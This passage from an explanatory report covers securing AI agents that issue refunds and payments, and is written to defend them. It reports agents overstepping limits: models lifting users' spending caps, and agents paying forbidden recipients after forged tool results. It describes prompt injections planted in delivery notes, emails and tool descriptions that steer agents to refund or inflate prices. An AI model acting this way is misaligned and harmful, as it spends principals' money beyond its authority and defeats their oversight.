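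This human-in-the-loop step may not involve a human. The standalone version of Fin sends the request to the merchant's own system, which can pass it to a person or apply its own rules. The May release also let merchants connect their internal AI agents in the same way. A merchant can have good reasons to automate the answer, but it is then an auditor's decision rather than a person's approval, and anyone reviewing the shop's controls needs to know which it was. The standalone version doesn't record individual decisions in Intercom, so the merchant's system has to record them.

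### Whether a misled model can skip the gate

If someone plants text in the delivery notes telling the agent that the manager has already agreed to the refund, the result depends on where in the process the shop pauses for approval.

A confirmation written only into the prompt gives the least protection, because the planted text can persuade the model not to ask.

Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement*, a tutorial written with the software company Portia AI, combines a prompt with a pause in code. Its example agent reads an email about a hoverboard that doesn't work. Following the prompt, the model compares the email with a refund policy and decides whether to refund the customer. If it decides to issue the refund, ordinary code pauses before calling the `create_refund` tool until a person types "y". An instruction planted in the email could change how the model applies the policy, but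 it could not prevent the pause.

The framework, the ready-made code that runs the agent's loop, can provide the same kind of pause. In AI SDK, tools run as soon as the model calls them unless the programmer sets a rule. In one of its examples, the code denies payments requested by anyone except an administrator, holds an administrator's payment above 1,000 for approval, and allows smaller ones. For a held payment, the model's call produces an approval request instead of running the tool. The application collects the decision and runs the agent again, and the tool runs only if the payment was approved.

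Cloudflare offers a similar gate for agents that write and run short programs. The program stops just before the protected call. After approval, it restarts from the beginning, but the system replays the saved results of completed steps instead of repeating them. An agent that had emailed the hotel before the pause would therefore not send the email twice.

A framework's gate covers only the tools that pass through it. AI SDK's approvals don't apply to tools that the model's provider runs on its own computers, and programmers can't use the same setting for the tools of subagents, helper agents that the main agent starts. If the shop's agent had a second way to reach the payment company, a pause on `issue_refund` would not cover it. Stripe's gate would cover that route if it also used an agent key, because Stripe checks the refund when it arrives.

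Fin is harder to classify. Sher, in *Fin Procedures explained*, describes it as "revisiting or skipping steps as needed", and it can also switch between procedures. This helps when a customer changes the subject halfway through a return, but it gives a model some say in which step comes next. Merchants can use fixed conditions and code for the parts that must not vary, and Intercom says Fin carries out defined steps "exactly as defined". Fin waits once it reaches the approval step, but it is unclear whether a misled model could reach the refund without passing through that step. A merchant should test this before relying on the approval step.

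| Rank | Where the pause is | Example | Can a misled model skip it? |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the payment company | Stripe | No, if the agent's key and the rule cover the action |
| 2 | In the code that runs the tools | AI SDK, Cloudflare | No, for tools that pass through the gate |
| 3 | In a procedure that a model follows | Fin | Possibly, before it reaches the step |
| 4 | In the prompt | "Ask the manager first" | Yes |

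A merchant can use more than one of these. Tarn Lamps's own code, which has the delivery dates, could hold policy exceptions, and Stripe could hold any refund above $357. If the programmers made a mistake in their gate, Stripe would still hold a large refund. A refund that met both conditions would need two approvals, but few refunds would meet both.

### Who may approve

If an agent asks the café owner whether to refund $500 to his card, he will say yes. His answer confirms that he wants the money, but the $500 belongs to Tarn Lamps, so only someone acting for the shop can approve the refund.

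A programmer could easily confuse the person in the chat with the person who should approve the refund. AI SDK's manual setting is called `user-approval`, and its sample code puts the Approve and Deny buttons in the chat window. This makes sense for a coding assistant, because the person in the chat owns the files that the agent might delete. In a shop's support chat, that person is the customer, so a programmer who copied the sample would let customers approve their own refunds.

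A customer's consent is still useful when a mistake would hurt the customer. For example, the agent should ask Nora Beck if she agrees before giving her store credit instead of $50 in cash, because she may never buy another lamp to use it on.

The merchant's approver should have authority over the money and should not be the person who requested the refund. Stripe lets a merchant name individual approvers or choose a role, such as administrator or support specialist. Fin can send the approval question to a finance manager who has never worked in support. For very large payments, Cloudflare's guide includes sample code that waits for several approvals and rejects a second approval from the same person.

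The user of a personal agent needs to read the request where the agent can't alter it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard for purchases made by agents. Google has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure logins. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls the place where the user reads the request a trusted surface and forbids using a language model to run it. If Nora's agent wrote its own approval screen, text from a stranger's email could lead it to display "Tarn Lamps, $50" above a payment to the stranger's account.

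### Tying an approval to one refund

On Sunday the hotel writes again to report a ninth broken lamp. The shop now owes it $450, so the agent raises its proposed refund from $400 to $450. If the manager reads Friday's request on Monday and approves $400, the system should not refund $450, even though the customer, order and reason are the same. Binding ties an approval to one exact action, so a changed amount or payee needs a new approval. Some products have executed a different action from the one the person approved.

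Banks in the European Union have followed a similar rule for years, called dynamic linking (Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389). When Nora pays a shop online and her bank asks her to confirm, the bank must make her aware of the amount and the payee. The resulting authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either makes it invalid. A code for a $50 payment to Tarn Lamps can't be used to pay Tarn Lamps $60 or to pay someone else $50.

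The bank must also protect the information on Nora's screen from tampering at every stage. Otherwise, a criminal could leave the payment alone and change what she sees.

For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the payees, but it doesn't have to be specific to the amount each payee receives. If Tarn Lamps' manager approved 20 small refunds with one click, the shop would do better to tie her approval to each refund's amount as well.

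The duty applies when a payer starts an electronic payment remotely, according to the EBA, the EU's banking authority. It was designed for customers making payments, so merchants can use it as a model for refunds but are not obliged to apply it to them. The EU is replacing the directive behind it. Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* (2026) reported that the new text went to national representatives in April and that formal adoption was expected during the year.

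### How AP2 binds a purchase

AP2 carries dynamic linking over to agents through mandates, which are digitally signed permissions. Suppose Nora asks her agent to buy a second lamp and wants to approve the purchase herself. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes the steps:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed copy of the final order.
2. The agent prepares two mandates, one for the order and one for the payment.
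3. The trusted surface shows Nora their contents, and she confirms who she is, perhaps with a fingerprint.
4. The trusted surface signs both mandates.
5. The company that holds her payment details checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
6. The shop compares the order mandate with the current basket and starts the payment.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* says the payment permission must include the payee, the exact amount and the payment method. The permission also contains a hash of the shop's signed order, which is a short code calculated from the order's text that changes if the text changes. If the shop raised the price or swapped the lamp after Nora approved, the new order would no longer match the hash, and she would have to approve again. For the same reason, her permission can't be used to pay for a different order later.

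Everyone who checks a mandate has to do so with ordinary code, even a company that otherwise uses a language model to communicate.

If Nora prefers not to be asked about each purchase, she signs an open mandate, which sets limits instead of an exact amount. The limits can include a list of payees, a price range, a total budget and how often the agent may buy. In the specification's example, the mandate lets the agent spend up to $200 at one named shop within an hour, and the agent makes a $199 purchase. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish, and it requires the agent to wait for a rejection before presenting another open mandate.

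An open mandate gives weaker protection because a misled agent could still spend $200 at the permitted shop on something Nora doesn't want. The agent could not pay the stranger who posed as Tarn Lamps, since his account would not be on the list. If the shop can't tell whether a purchase fits the limits, it can return an error that brings Nora back to approve the final order.

The signed mandates and the receipts for them also serve as evidence in a dispute, including evidence of what the customer had allowed.

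### Binding the hotel's refund

AP2 covers purchases, but a shop can bind refunds in much the same way. Tarn Lamps' software could save a record like this when the manager approves:

```json
{
  "action": "issue_refund",
  "order_number": "1103",
  "amount": 40000,
  "currency": "usd",
  "destination": "original_card",
  "approved_by": "support_manager",
  "valid_for_hours": 24,
  "uses_left": 1
}
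```

Just before paying, the software compares the pending call with the record. A call for 45000 cents fails the comparison and goes back to the manager. A call that matches uses up the approval, so a second $400 refund would need a new approval. If the software has to resend the request after a lost connection, it should attach the same idempotency key.

AI SDK has a version of this check that programmers have to switch on. The server signs each approval request with a secret key, and the signature covers the tool's name, the call's identifier and all the details the model supplied. If any of these change, the server rejects the approval. The documentation recommends the check for tools that spend money, because in the usual chat design the user's device sends back the record of earlier approvals.

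With Stripe's approvals for agent keys, the agent never resends the refund request after approval, so the refund issued is less likely to differ from the one approved. An agent that works through an employee's login does resend it, which makes it more important to compare the new request with the approved one.

The facts can also change while the call stays the same. By Monday the hotel may have received its $400 from another employee, or asked its bank to reverse the original payment. AI SDK runs the merchant's approval rule again before it executes a held call, and a denial at that point overrides the person's approval. Tarn Lamps could use this rule to check the order's refunds and disputes one last time.

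Binding ensures that the business pays exactly what was approved, but not that the refund is deserved. If a manager had believed the planted claim behind the $3,612.59 refund in Liu and colleagues' test and approved the refund, binding would not have stopped the payment.

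## How well people judge approval requests

Tarn Lamps' $357 threshold for holding refunds is based on the assumption that its support manager will approve about a quarter of the bad refunds she reviews. That figure comes from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, who also tested how much the design of a request affects the reviewer's decision.

### Four versions of the same request

Ordinary approval prompts show only the next step. In one of the experiment's scenarios, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the email tool, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who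 knows what went into the file can tell that sending it would break the user's instruction.

Similarly, the $3,612.59 refund in Liu and colleagues' test had the correct order, amount and payee. The problem was in what had happened earlier.

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests in email, cloud documents and purchasing. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six on legitimate requests and six on requests that broke the user's instructions, which gives 960 decisions in all. The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four interfaces:

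- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact contents of the tool call.
- The log added the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done so far, in time order.
- The ledger contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the result. It quoted the user's instructions, listed the pending action, and stated in one place what that action and the earlier steps would do together.

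The ledger did not show whether the action broke the instructions, so the reviewer still had to decide. The main measure was the unsafe approval rate, the share of bad requests that people approved.

| Interface | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median decision time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
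| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The unsafe approval rate was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt. Reorganising the same facts into the ledger lowered it by another 8.3 points, from 39 unsafe approvals out of 120 to 29. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and scenarios, the estimate was −7.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from −19.7 to 3.8, so the ledger may have made no difference to unsafe approvals or even slightly increased them. The evidence that it saved time compared with the log is a little stronger.

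People still made some mistakes with the ledger. They approved 7 of 40 requests whose fault was visible in the request itself, such as a forbidden recipient. When the fault depended on a connection across several steps, they approved 7 of 30, whether they had the log or the ledger. The researchers suggest that a single statement may be too compressed to explain a long chain of events.

The fuller interfaces also made people refuse more legitimate requests. Suppose the manager reviews 100 refunds, one of which is bad. She would refuse about 14 honest customers if she behaved like the people using the ledger, and about 8 if she behaved like those using the conventional prompt. In both cases, nearly all her refusals would be mistakes. She would probably refuse fewer honest customers in practice, because half the requests in the experiment were malicious, which gave participants good reason to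 be suspicious.

The participants were also unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and neither their own money nor an employer's was at risk. A support manager knows her shop's policy and may have to explain a bad refund to her boss. But she has to keep concentrating for months, while these sessions lasted about 20 minutes.

### A better refund request

Hossain and colleagues designed the ledger to quote the original restriction, show the exact action, state the combined consequence, and let the reviewer check every claim. A merchant can apply all four principles to refunds.

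Suppose a hotel bought ten lamps for $500 as order 1118 and reported that four arrived broken. Tarn Lamps refunded $200. Six days later the hotel writes that the money never came, and the agent proposes refunding another $200. Stripe's cap on refunds would allow this, but the shop's own code holds the request because it would be the second refund on the same order.

A conventional prompt might ask, "Refund $200 to the hotel for four broken lamps?" The manager could easily say yes. A fuller request would look like this:

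| Part of the request | What the manager reads |
|---|---|
| The shop's policy in its own words | "Full refund within 30 days of delivery if a lamp arrives broken." |
| The exact action | Refund $200.00 on order 1118 to the card that paid |
| The combined consequence | The shop already refunded $200 for these four lamps six days ago. This refund would bring the total to $400 for lamps that cost $200. |
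| What the shop doesn't know | Whether the first refund has reached the hotel. Only the customer's email says it has not. |
| Records to open | The order, the first refund, the delivery record and both emails |

The manager can open the record of the first refund and see that it is only six days old, so the money may still be on its way. She can deny the request and tell the hotel when to expect the money.

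Ordinary code should write the description of an action's consequence from the payment records, because an agent's summary may repeat a customer's false claim. The ledger likewise used a recording of the agent's actual tool calls, not the agent's account of them. The researchers also used that recording to block actions automatically.

But the experiment assumed that the ledger's statements were correct. Hossain and colleagues warn that a wrong but confident summary could mislead reviewers, and call for a test of whether reviewers would notice. Until someone runs that test, the shop should show the underlying records alongside the summary.

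The row about missing information is especially important for refunds because the shop has no record of whether a lamp arrived cracked. Even with a well-designed approval request, the manager could judge such a claim no better than the agent could. She would need new evidence, such as a photograph or the returned lamps.

A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual long list of steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt surer of their answers, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. In the ledger experiment, however, people's confidence matched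 their accuracy better with the ledger than with the log. A shop that redesigns its approval screen should therefore measure how many bad refunds get through, because managers may like the new screen even if it doesn't help them.

### Working with a deceived agent

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 8.6 percent of participants noticed when an agent was deceiving them, a much worse result than any in the table.

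In the study, 303 participants used agents for tasks such as choosing a job candidate, answering email and booking travel. The researchers had tampered with each agent or with the material it read. In the travel task, for example, an altered tool description made the agent inflate a price so that a preferred seller looked better. After three tasks, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

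The 8.6 percent applies to people who saw only a disclaimer at the start. The share who noticed something was 20.0 percent among people who saw a reminder beside each of the agent's replies, 25.0 percent among people whose work was interrupted by an alert, and 14.1 percent overall. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people in its methods but reports results for groups of 183, 60 and 60, so the comparison between warnings needs some caution.

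These people were trying to finish a task with an agent's help, and nobody asked them to approve or reject a pending payment. The result is therefore more relevant to someone in Nora Beck's position, who reads her personal agent's reply and has no particular reason to suspect it. It does not mean that Tarn Lamps' manager would approve 91 percent of fraudulent refunds.

The study is still relevant to approvals because it shows automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little. One participant described checking the first few results and trusting the rest. People who trusted the agent's answers less during a task noticed the attack 23.2 percent of the time, compared with 7.0 percent for those who trusted them more. This is only a correlation, and noticing something odd may have lowered their trust. But a refund request reaches the manager as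 a finished recommendation, often from an agent whose last 50 recommendations were right, so she has good reason to start by assuming this one is right too.

Interrupting alerts helped most when the answer was easy to check. In a web search task, 9.8 percent of people noticed the attack with the disclaimer and 50 percent with the interrupting alert. In the travel task, where they would have had to compare itineraries and prices, the figure rose only from 7.9 to 15 percent. So an interrupting alert alone may do little to help a manager who has to search three systems for a delivery date.

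### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue happens when people get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who may get dozens of permission requests from their coding agents in one session.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, such as by deleting or leaking them. In 105 of the reports, problems with user review contributed to the misuse. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval each time, often through a setting that programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge. A request to run a file called setup.py, for instance, looks routine, but approving it can authorise any code hidden inside the file.

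People rarely post a public report when an approval prompt works, so these figures are not failure rates. They show that fatigue can lead people to turn off approval altogether. A shop manager could do the same by raising the threshold to $1,000 during a busy week and forgetting to lower it.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was nearly as high, at 61 percent, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Similarly, a manager who reads every word of the agent's replies to customers might still approve its refunds without looking closely.

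Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said of the requests, "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6 percent said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so many people seem to pay more attention when an action could do damage.

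Self-reports like these probably make people look more careful than they are. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, in which users were often unaware of their lapses in overseeing agents.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about an automatic check for its coding agent, reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent.

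A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 99 of 100 refund requests are proper, a manager who judges every request correctly approves 99 percent of them. To find out whether she is paying attention, the shop would need to check whether she rejects the improper one.

### When bad requests are rare

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

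The rate was about 17 percent when the dangerous prompt came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more others. This is the most direct evidence here that people become less attentive as prompts accumulate.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing the prompts with its own automatic check, so it stood to benefit if human review looked weak. The testers' own files were also not at risk. A manager who is responsible for her shop's money should do better, but nobody knows by how much.

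The $536 threshold for the conventional prompt applies if the manager catches 45 percent of bad refunds. If she caught only 13.6 percent, the threshold would rise to about $1,770. At 5 percent, it would be about $4,800, more than nine times the largest usual order at Tarn Lamps.

There is another reason besides fatigue to expect a low figure. Psychologists have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, even when the task is otherwise the same. They call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly because it matters for airport security and cancer screening. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

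*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that when targets are rare, people mainly start to demand more evidence before reporting one, and do not become much worse at telling targets from other objects. They may also stop searching sooner. Experience offers little protection, since radiologists and airport security officers show similar patterns to novices.

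The manager's queue has the same imbalance. If 1 percent of held refunds are bad and she reviews ten a day, she will see a bad one about once every ten working days. By then she will have approved about 99 proper ones, and approving will have become the obvious answer.

The comparison has limits because reading a few facts about an order is a different task from searching an X-ray for a weapon. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, because a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers taught them to expect nothing. A manager seldom gets such quick feedback on a refund. The effect may therefore be weaker at Tarn Lamps than in those experiments, though the shop would be unwise to rely on that.

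### Asking less often

Human approval need not be a formality, because the low refusal rates may be due to the prompts as much as to the people. The same users who refused only 3 percent of permission prompts rejected 39 percent of the plans that Anthropic's agent presented to them. Some of those rejections must have been about taste rather than danger, but they show that people are willing to disagree with an agent when a question deserves thought. In the 80-person experiment, better evidence also cut the unsafe approval rate by more than half.

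One remedy is to send people fewer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a personal agent through a simulated day of email, travel and small purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's goals and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass nobody had asked for.

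One group had to approve or deny all 18 actions, 7 of which were unrequested, and approved 40.3 percent of the unrequested ones. For a second group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and asked about the other 10, including all 7 unrequested ones. This group approved 46.1 percent of the unrequested actions, so it blocked no more of them than the first group did, even though they made up most of its prompts.

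A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They received 10.9 prompts on average, and the share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the first group. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, 133 did so because a participant approved them. People in all three groups still felt highly in control.

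These approvals were not all mistakes. A user offered a lounge pass may decide that she wants to spend her own money on it. A merchant's manager has less freedom, because the shop's policy determines which refunds are proper. Eighteen prompts in about 11 minutes may be too few to cause much fatigue, so the study can't show what happens when a manager's queue falls from 100 requests a day to 10. It does show that cutting the number of prompts is not enough by itself.

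*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a simulation of fatigue, in which each prompt makes the next approval more likely. Showing fewer prompts helped only if the important ones remained. The researchers assumed the amount of fatigue and tested no people, so this result only shows what their model implies.

Choosing "ask" over "allow" or "never" only postpones the decision, so it is less safe a compromise than it can feel. Tarn Lamps might instead block payouts outright, so that the manager can't approve one by mistake. Similarly, Nora could forbid her agent to pay any account it has never paid before, and make an exception when she really needs one.

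### Training the approver

General warnings seem to do little. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70 percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. Knowing about the risks probably did not cause this difference. Heavier users of agents may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, although the difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

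Technical expertise didn't help in Li and colleagues' experiment either. Among participants who saw only a disclaimer, 6.8 percent of those with advanced computing skills noticed an attack, compared with 9.6 percent of the others. The researchers suggest that experts focused on the quality of the agent's work and assumed the agent had produced it honestly.

A specific habit may help more than knowing about the danger. Developers in the survey who compared the old and new versions of their code were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action, including destructive commands, without close review. This is also a correlation, so careful people may simply do both. The equivalent for the manager would be comparing the customer's story with the delivery date and the list of earlier refunds every time, even when the story sounds right.

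Li and colleagues also recommend letting people experience simulated attacks in a safe setting. Among participants who received the two stronger warnings and noticed an attack, more than 90 percent said they would be more cautious in future. The researchers did not test whether these participants went on to catch more attacks, and people who have just noticed an attack are not typical.

### Planting test requests

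To keep screeners alert, airport security software sometimes adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then immediately identifies it as a test. In many countries the system is compulsory, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Their 102 participants looked for a letter T among slightly misshapen Ls, and only 10 percent of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. For about half the participants, the researchers scattered another 50 displays with a T among the ordinary ones and gave feedback after each. The rest got 50 extra displays in a single block, half of them with a T. Both methods helped people find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent.

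The tests seem to have worked by making targets feel more common, but they also had to resemble the real targets. When participants looked for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter appeared more often in the tests. A manager whose test requests all had forged delivery dates might therefore get better at spotting forged dates but no better at noticing a second refund on the same order. The shop would have to vary its tests and update them as customers invented new false claims.

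Other evidence is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research that tested several ways to improve searches for rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. At Tarn Lamps, a false alarm would mean denying an honest customer her refund. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people examine each scan. A second approver would cost the shop more per refund, but it could reserve one for its largest payments.

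None of these experiments used refund requests, so a merchant that planted tests would be running its own experiment. In Becker and colleagues' scattered version, one display in six was a test. A manager who saw ten real requests a day would need two tests a day to match that proportion, which would cost about $4 a day at the earlier figure of $2 a review. The software would have to recognise the tests and make sure that approving one never paid anybody.

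The shop could also use the tests to estimate what share of bad refunds its own manager catches. Its current estimate comes from 80 volunteers. After 20 working days, she would have judged 40 tests. If she refused 30 of them, the true share she catches would probably be between 59 and 87 percent, at least for bad refunds like the ones the shop had thought to invent.

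## Checks that work without a person

Volunteers in the 80-person experiment still approved about a quarter of the bad requests, even with the best approval screen. Software can reject some bad refunds before the support manager at Tarn Lamps sees them, and it applies the same rule to the hundredth refund of the day as to the first. But some automatic checks raise so many false alarms that they could make her judgement worse.

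### Fixed limits

The simplest checks compare a pending refund with the shop's payment records. Ordinary code can do this without a language model.

| Limit | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| No more than the customer paid | $500 for one $50 lamp, after a slip with the cents | $500 for ten intact lamps |
| Only to the original payment method | A refund to a stranger's card | A refund to the café owner's own card |
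| One refund per order | A hotel's second $200 for the same four lamps | The first false claim on an order |
| A daily total | Most of a fast attack copied from a forum | One undeserved refund an hour |

A legitimate refund never exceeds the payment, so software can reject any call that breaks the first limit. The other three limits have legitimate exceptions. For example, a customer may have closed the card she paid with, or a hotel may find a second broken lamp a day after reporting the first. If a refund breaks one of these three limits, the software should hold it for the manager.

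In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) measured how much a fixed check on each transfer adds to a model's own resistance to manipulation. Uchibeke's company, APort, develops payment checks for agents. It held a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, in which people tried to talk a simulated bank's agent into paying someone it was not allowed to pay. Uchibeke then replayed their 4,371 attacks on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, with and without the check.

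When the rules allowed payments to only some recipients, models without the check paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, this happened in none of 69,297 runs, and 25,370 of those runs still included a permitted payment.

The 140 failures came from only 24 contest sessions, so they don't give a typical failure rate. In 112 of the failures, the attacker had typed a forged tool result that made it look as if the bank's software had already verified the recipient. Seven of the 14 models failed this way at least once. The forgery resembles the fake payment record that fooled Varda, the fictional travel agent. It had no effect on the fixed check, which compared the recipient with a list and didn't use the conversation.

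A list of permitted recipients can also block a payment that a second model would allow. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes a small test in which two models each operated a cryptocurrency wallet. Both proposed a deposit to a fraudulent service that appeared in some documentation. A list of permitted addresses blocked the deposit, but two versions of a model-based judge allowed it in a scripted repeat.

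A list of permitted recipients gives less protection for refunds, because the café owner wants his $500 on his own card, which the list would permit. Uchibeke acknowledges that the list does not show whether the person asking was entitled to the money. The contest also included no ordinary requests, so it can't show how often such a check would block an honest request.

These limits work only if the agent cannot change them. According to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), nine of ten frontier models in a Cornell Tech and Yale study lifted users' spending caps when they had the access to do so. The shop should give its agent a payment key that cannot edit approval rules, and keep the code that counts the daily total where the agent can't access it. Nora Beck should set her personal agent's cap with her bank, and confirm any change on a device the agent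 can't use.

### Choosing from a menu

An agent acting within its limits can still issue a refund for any reason, including a command it found in the delivery notes. Some designs prevent this by restricting what retrieved text can influence.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) collected several such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. One of the strictest is the action-selector pattern, in which the model reads a request and picks an action from a fixed list. Software carries out the action, and the result never goes back to the model.

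Tarn Lamps might offer its model four actions: explain the refund policy, send an invoice, refund a breakage, or pass the ticket to the manager. After reading Nora's email, the model would choose to refund a breakage. Code would then find her order, check the delivery date and any earlier refunds, pay her $50, and send a reply that an employee wrote in advance.

The café owner's planted command fails under this design because no model reads it. He asks for a copy of his invoice, the model chooses to send one, and code fetches order 1077, with the command still in its delivery notes.

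The customer could put the command in his email instead, since the model has to read that. The model might then choose to refund a breakage he never reported. But he can gain only what is on the menu, and the code would still hold the refund because the lamps arrived 45 days ago.

The shop would lose much of what it wanted from an agent, because the model could not look at an order and then ask a useful question about it or explain why a parcel was late. Even when a hotel emails to report that eight of ten lamps are broken, the action needs a number, which would have to come from that email.

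### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a more flexible design that divides the work between two models. The first turns a trusted request into a short program before it reads any outside text. The second reads the outside text but cannot call tools, and only fills in values the program needs.

For a broken lamp, the program might look like this:

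```python
ticket = read_ticket(ticket_id)
broken = ask_reader(ticket.text, "Did a lamp arrive broken?", yes_or_no)
order = read_order(ticket.order_number)

if broken and order.days_since_delivery <= 30:
    issue_refund(order.number, order.amount, order.card)
```

The line with `ask_reader` sends the email to the second model, which can answer only yes or no. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks that record against the merchant's rules. For example, Tarn Lamps could require the refund amount and the card to come from the order, so a figure in a customer's email could never set the refund amount.

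The first model wrote the program without reading the email, so a command in the email cannot add a line to the program. At worst, it can change a "no" to a "yes".

CaMeL needs a request from a trusted person, which suits a personal agent. If Nora asks her agent to pay her electricity bill using her saved payees, the program contains one payment to one company, and a stranger's email can't add another. At Tarn Lamps the requests come from customers, so the shop has to supply the trusted instruction itself. Once it has one program for breakages and another for invoices, it has more or less built a conventional refund system that uses a language model to read the mail. That system may be worth building, but it is less adaptable than the agents vendors advertise.

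*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared CaMeL with other defences on simulated tasks. No fixed attack succeeded against CaMeL, but agents using it performed about 20 percent worse on ordinary tasks and used about five times as many tokens. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as incompatible with open-ended agents, which read the result of each tool call before choosing the next.

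### Later designs

Researchers have since tried to recover some of that flexibility. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let users influence what an agent may do. One of them, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES, which labels data and restricts where data with each label may go, using rules fixed in the system's design. PRUDENTIA lets the user override the default rules, but it asks about them on every query, so a person again does some of the work that the design was supposed to remove.

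ClawGuard, which Zhao and colleagues built, asks the user for most permissions before the agent reads any outside text. A model turns the user's goal into rules about which tools, files and internet addresses the agent may use, and the user confirms them. Software then allows calls that fit the rules, blocks forbidden ones, and asks the user about any the rules don't settle. In three tests with instructions hidden in web pages, files and similar material, every attack failed, but at least 92.78 percent also failed without ClawGuard because the models resisted them. In a test where attackers hid instructions in tool descriptions, about 10 percent of attacks still succeeded.

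AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, tests what caused a call. When the agent proposes a call, the software reruns the step with a version of the outside text that keeps the information but weakens anything that works as an instruction. If the agent no longer proposes the call, an instruction in the text probably caused it, so the software blocks the call. In tests, fixed attacks never succeeded, agents' performance fell by about 3 percent, and token use roughly doubled. Attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded 6.6 percent of the time on one model, Gemini 2.5.

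### Why a false fact gets through

Suppose the café owner had written on the fifth day after delivery and falsely claimed that all ten lamps arrived cracked. With the menu, the model would correctly choose to refund a breakage. With CaMeL, the second model would correctly answer that the customer reports broken lamps. The delivery date would be genuine, the $500 would come from the order, and the money would go to the card used for the purchase, so the shop would lose $500 even though both systems worked as designed.

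AttriGuard would probably allow this refund too. The weakened version of his email would still contain the report of ten cracked lamps, so the agent would propose the same refund again.

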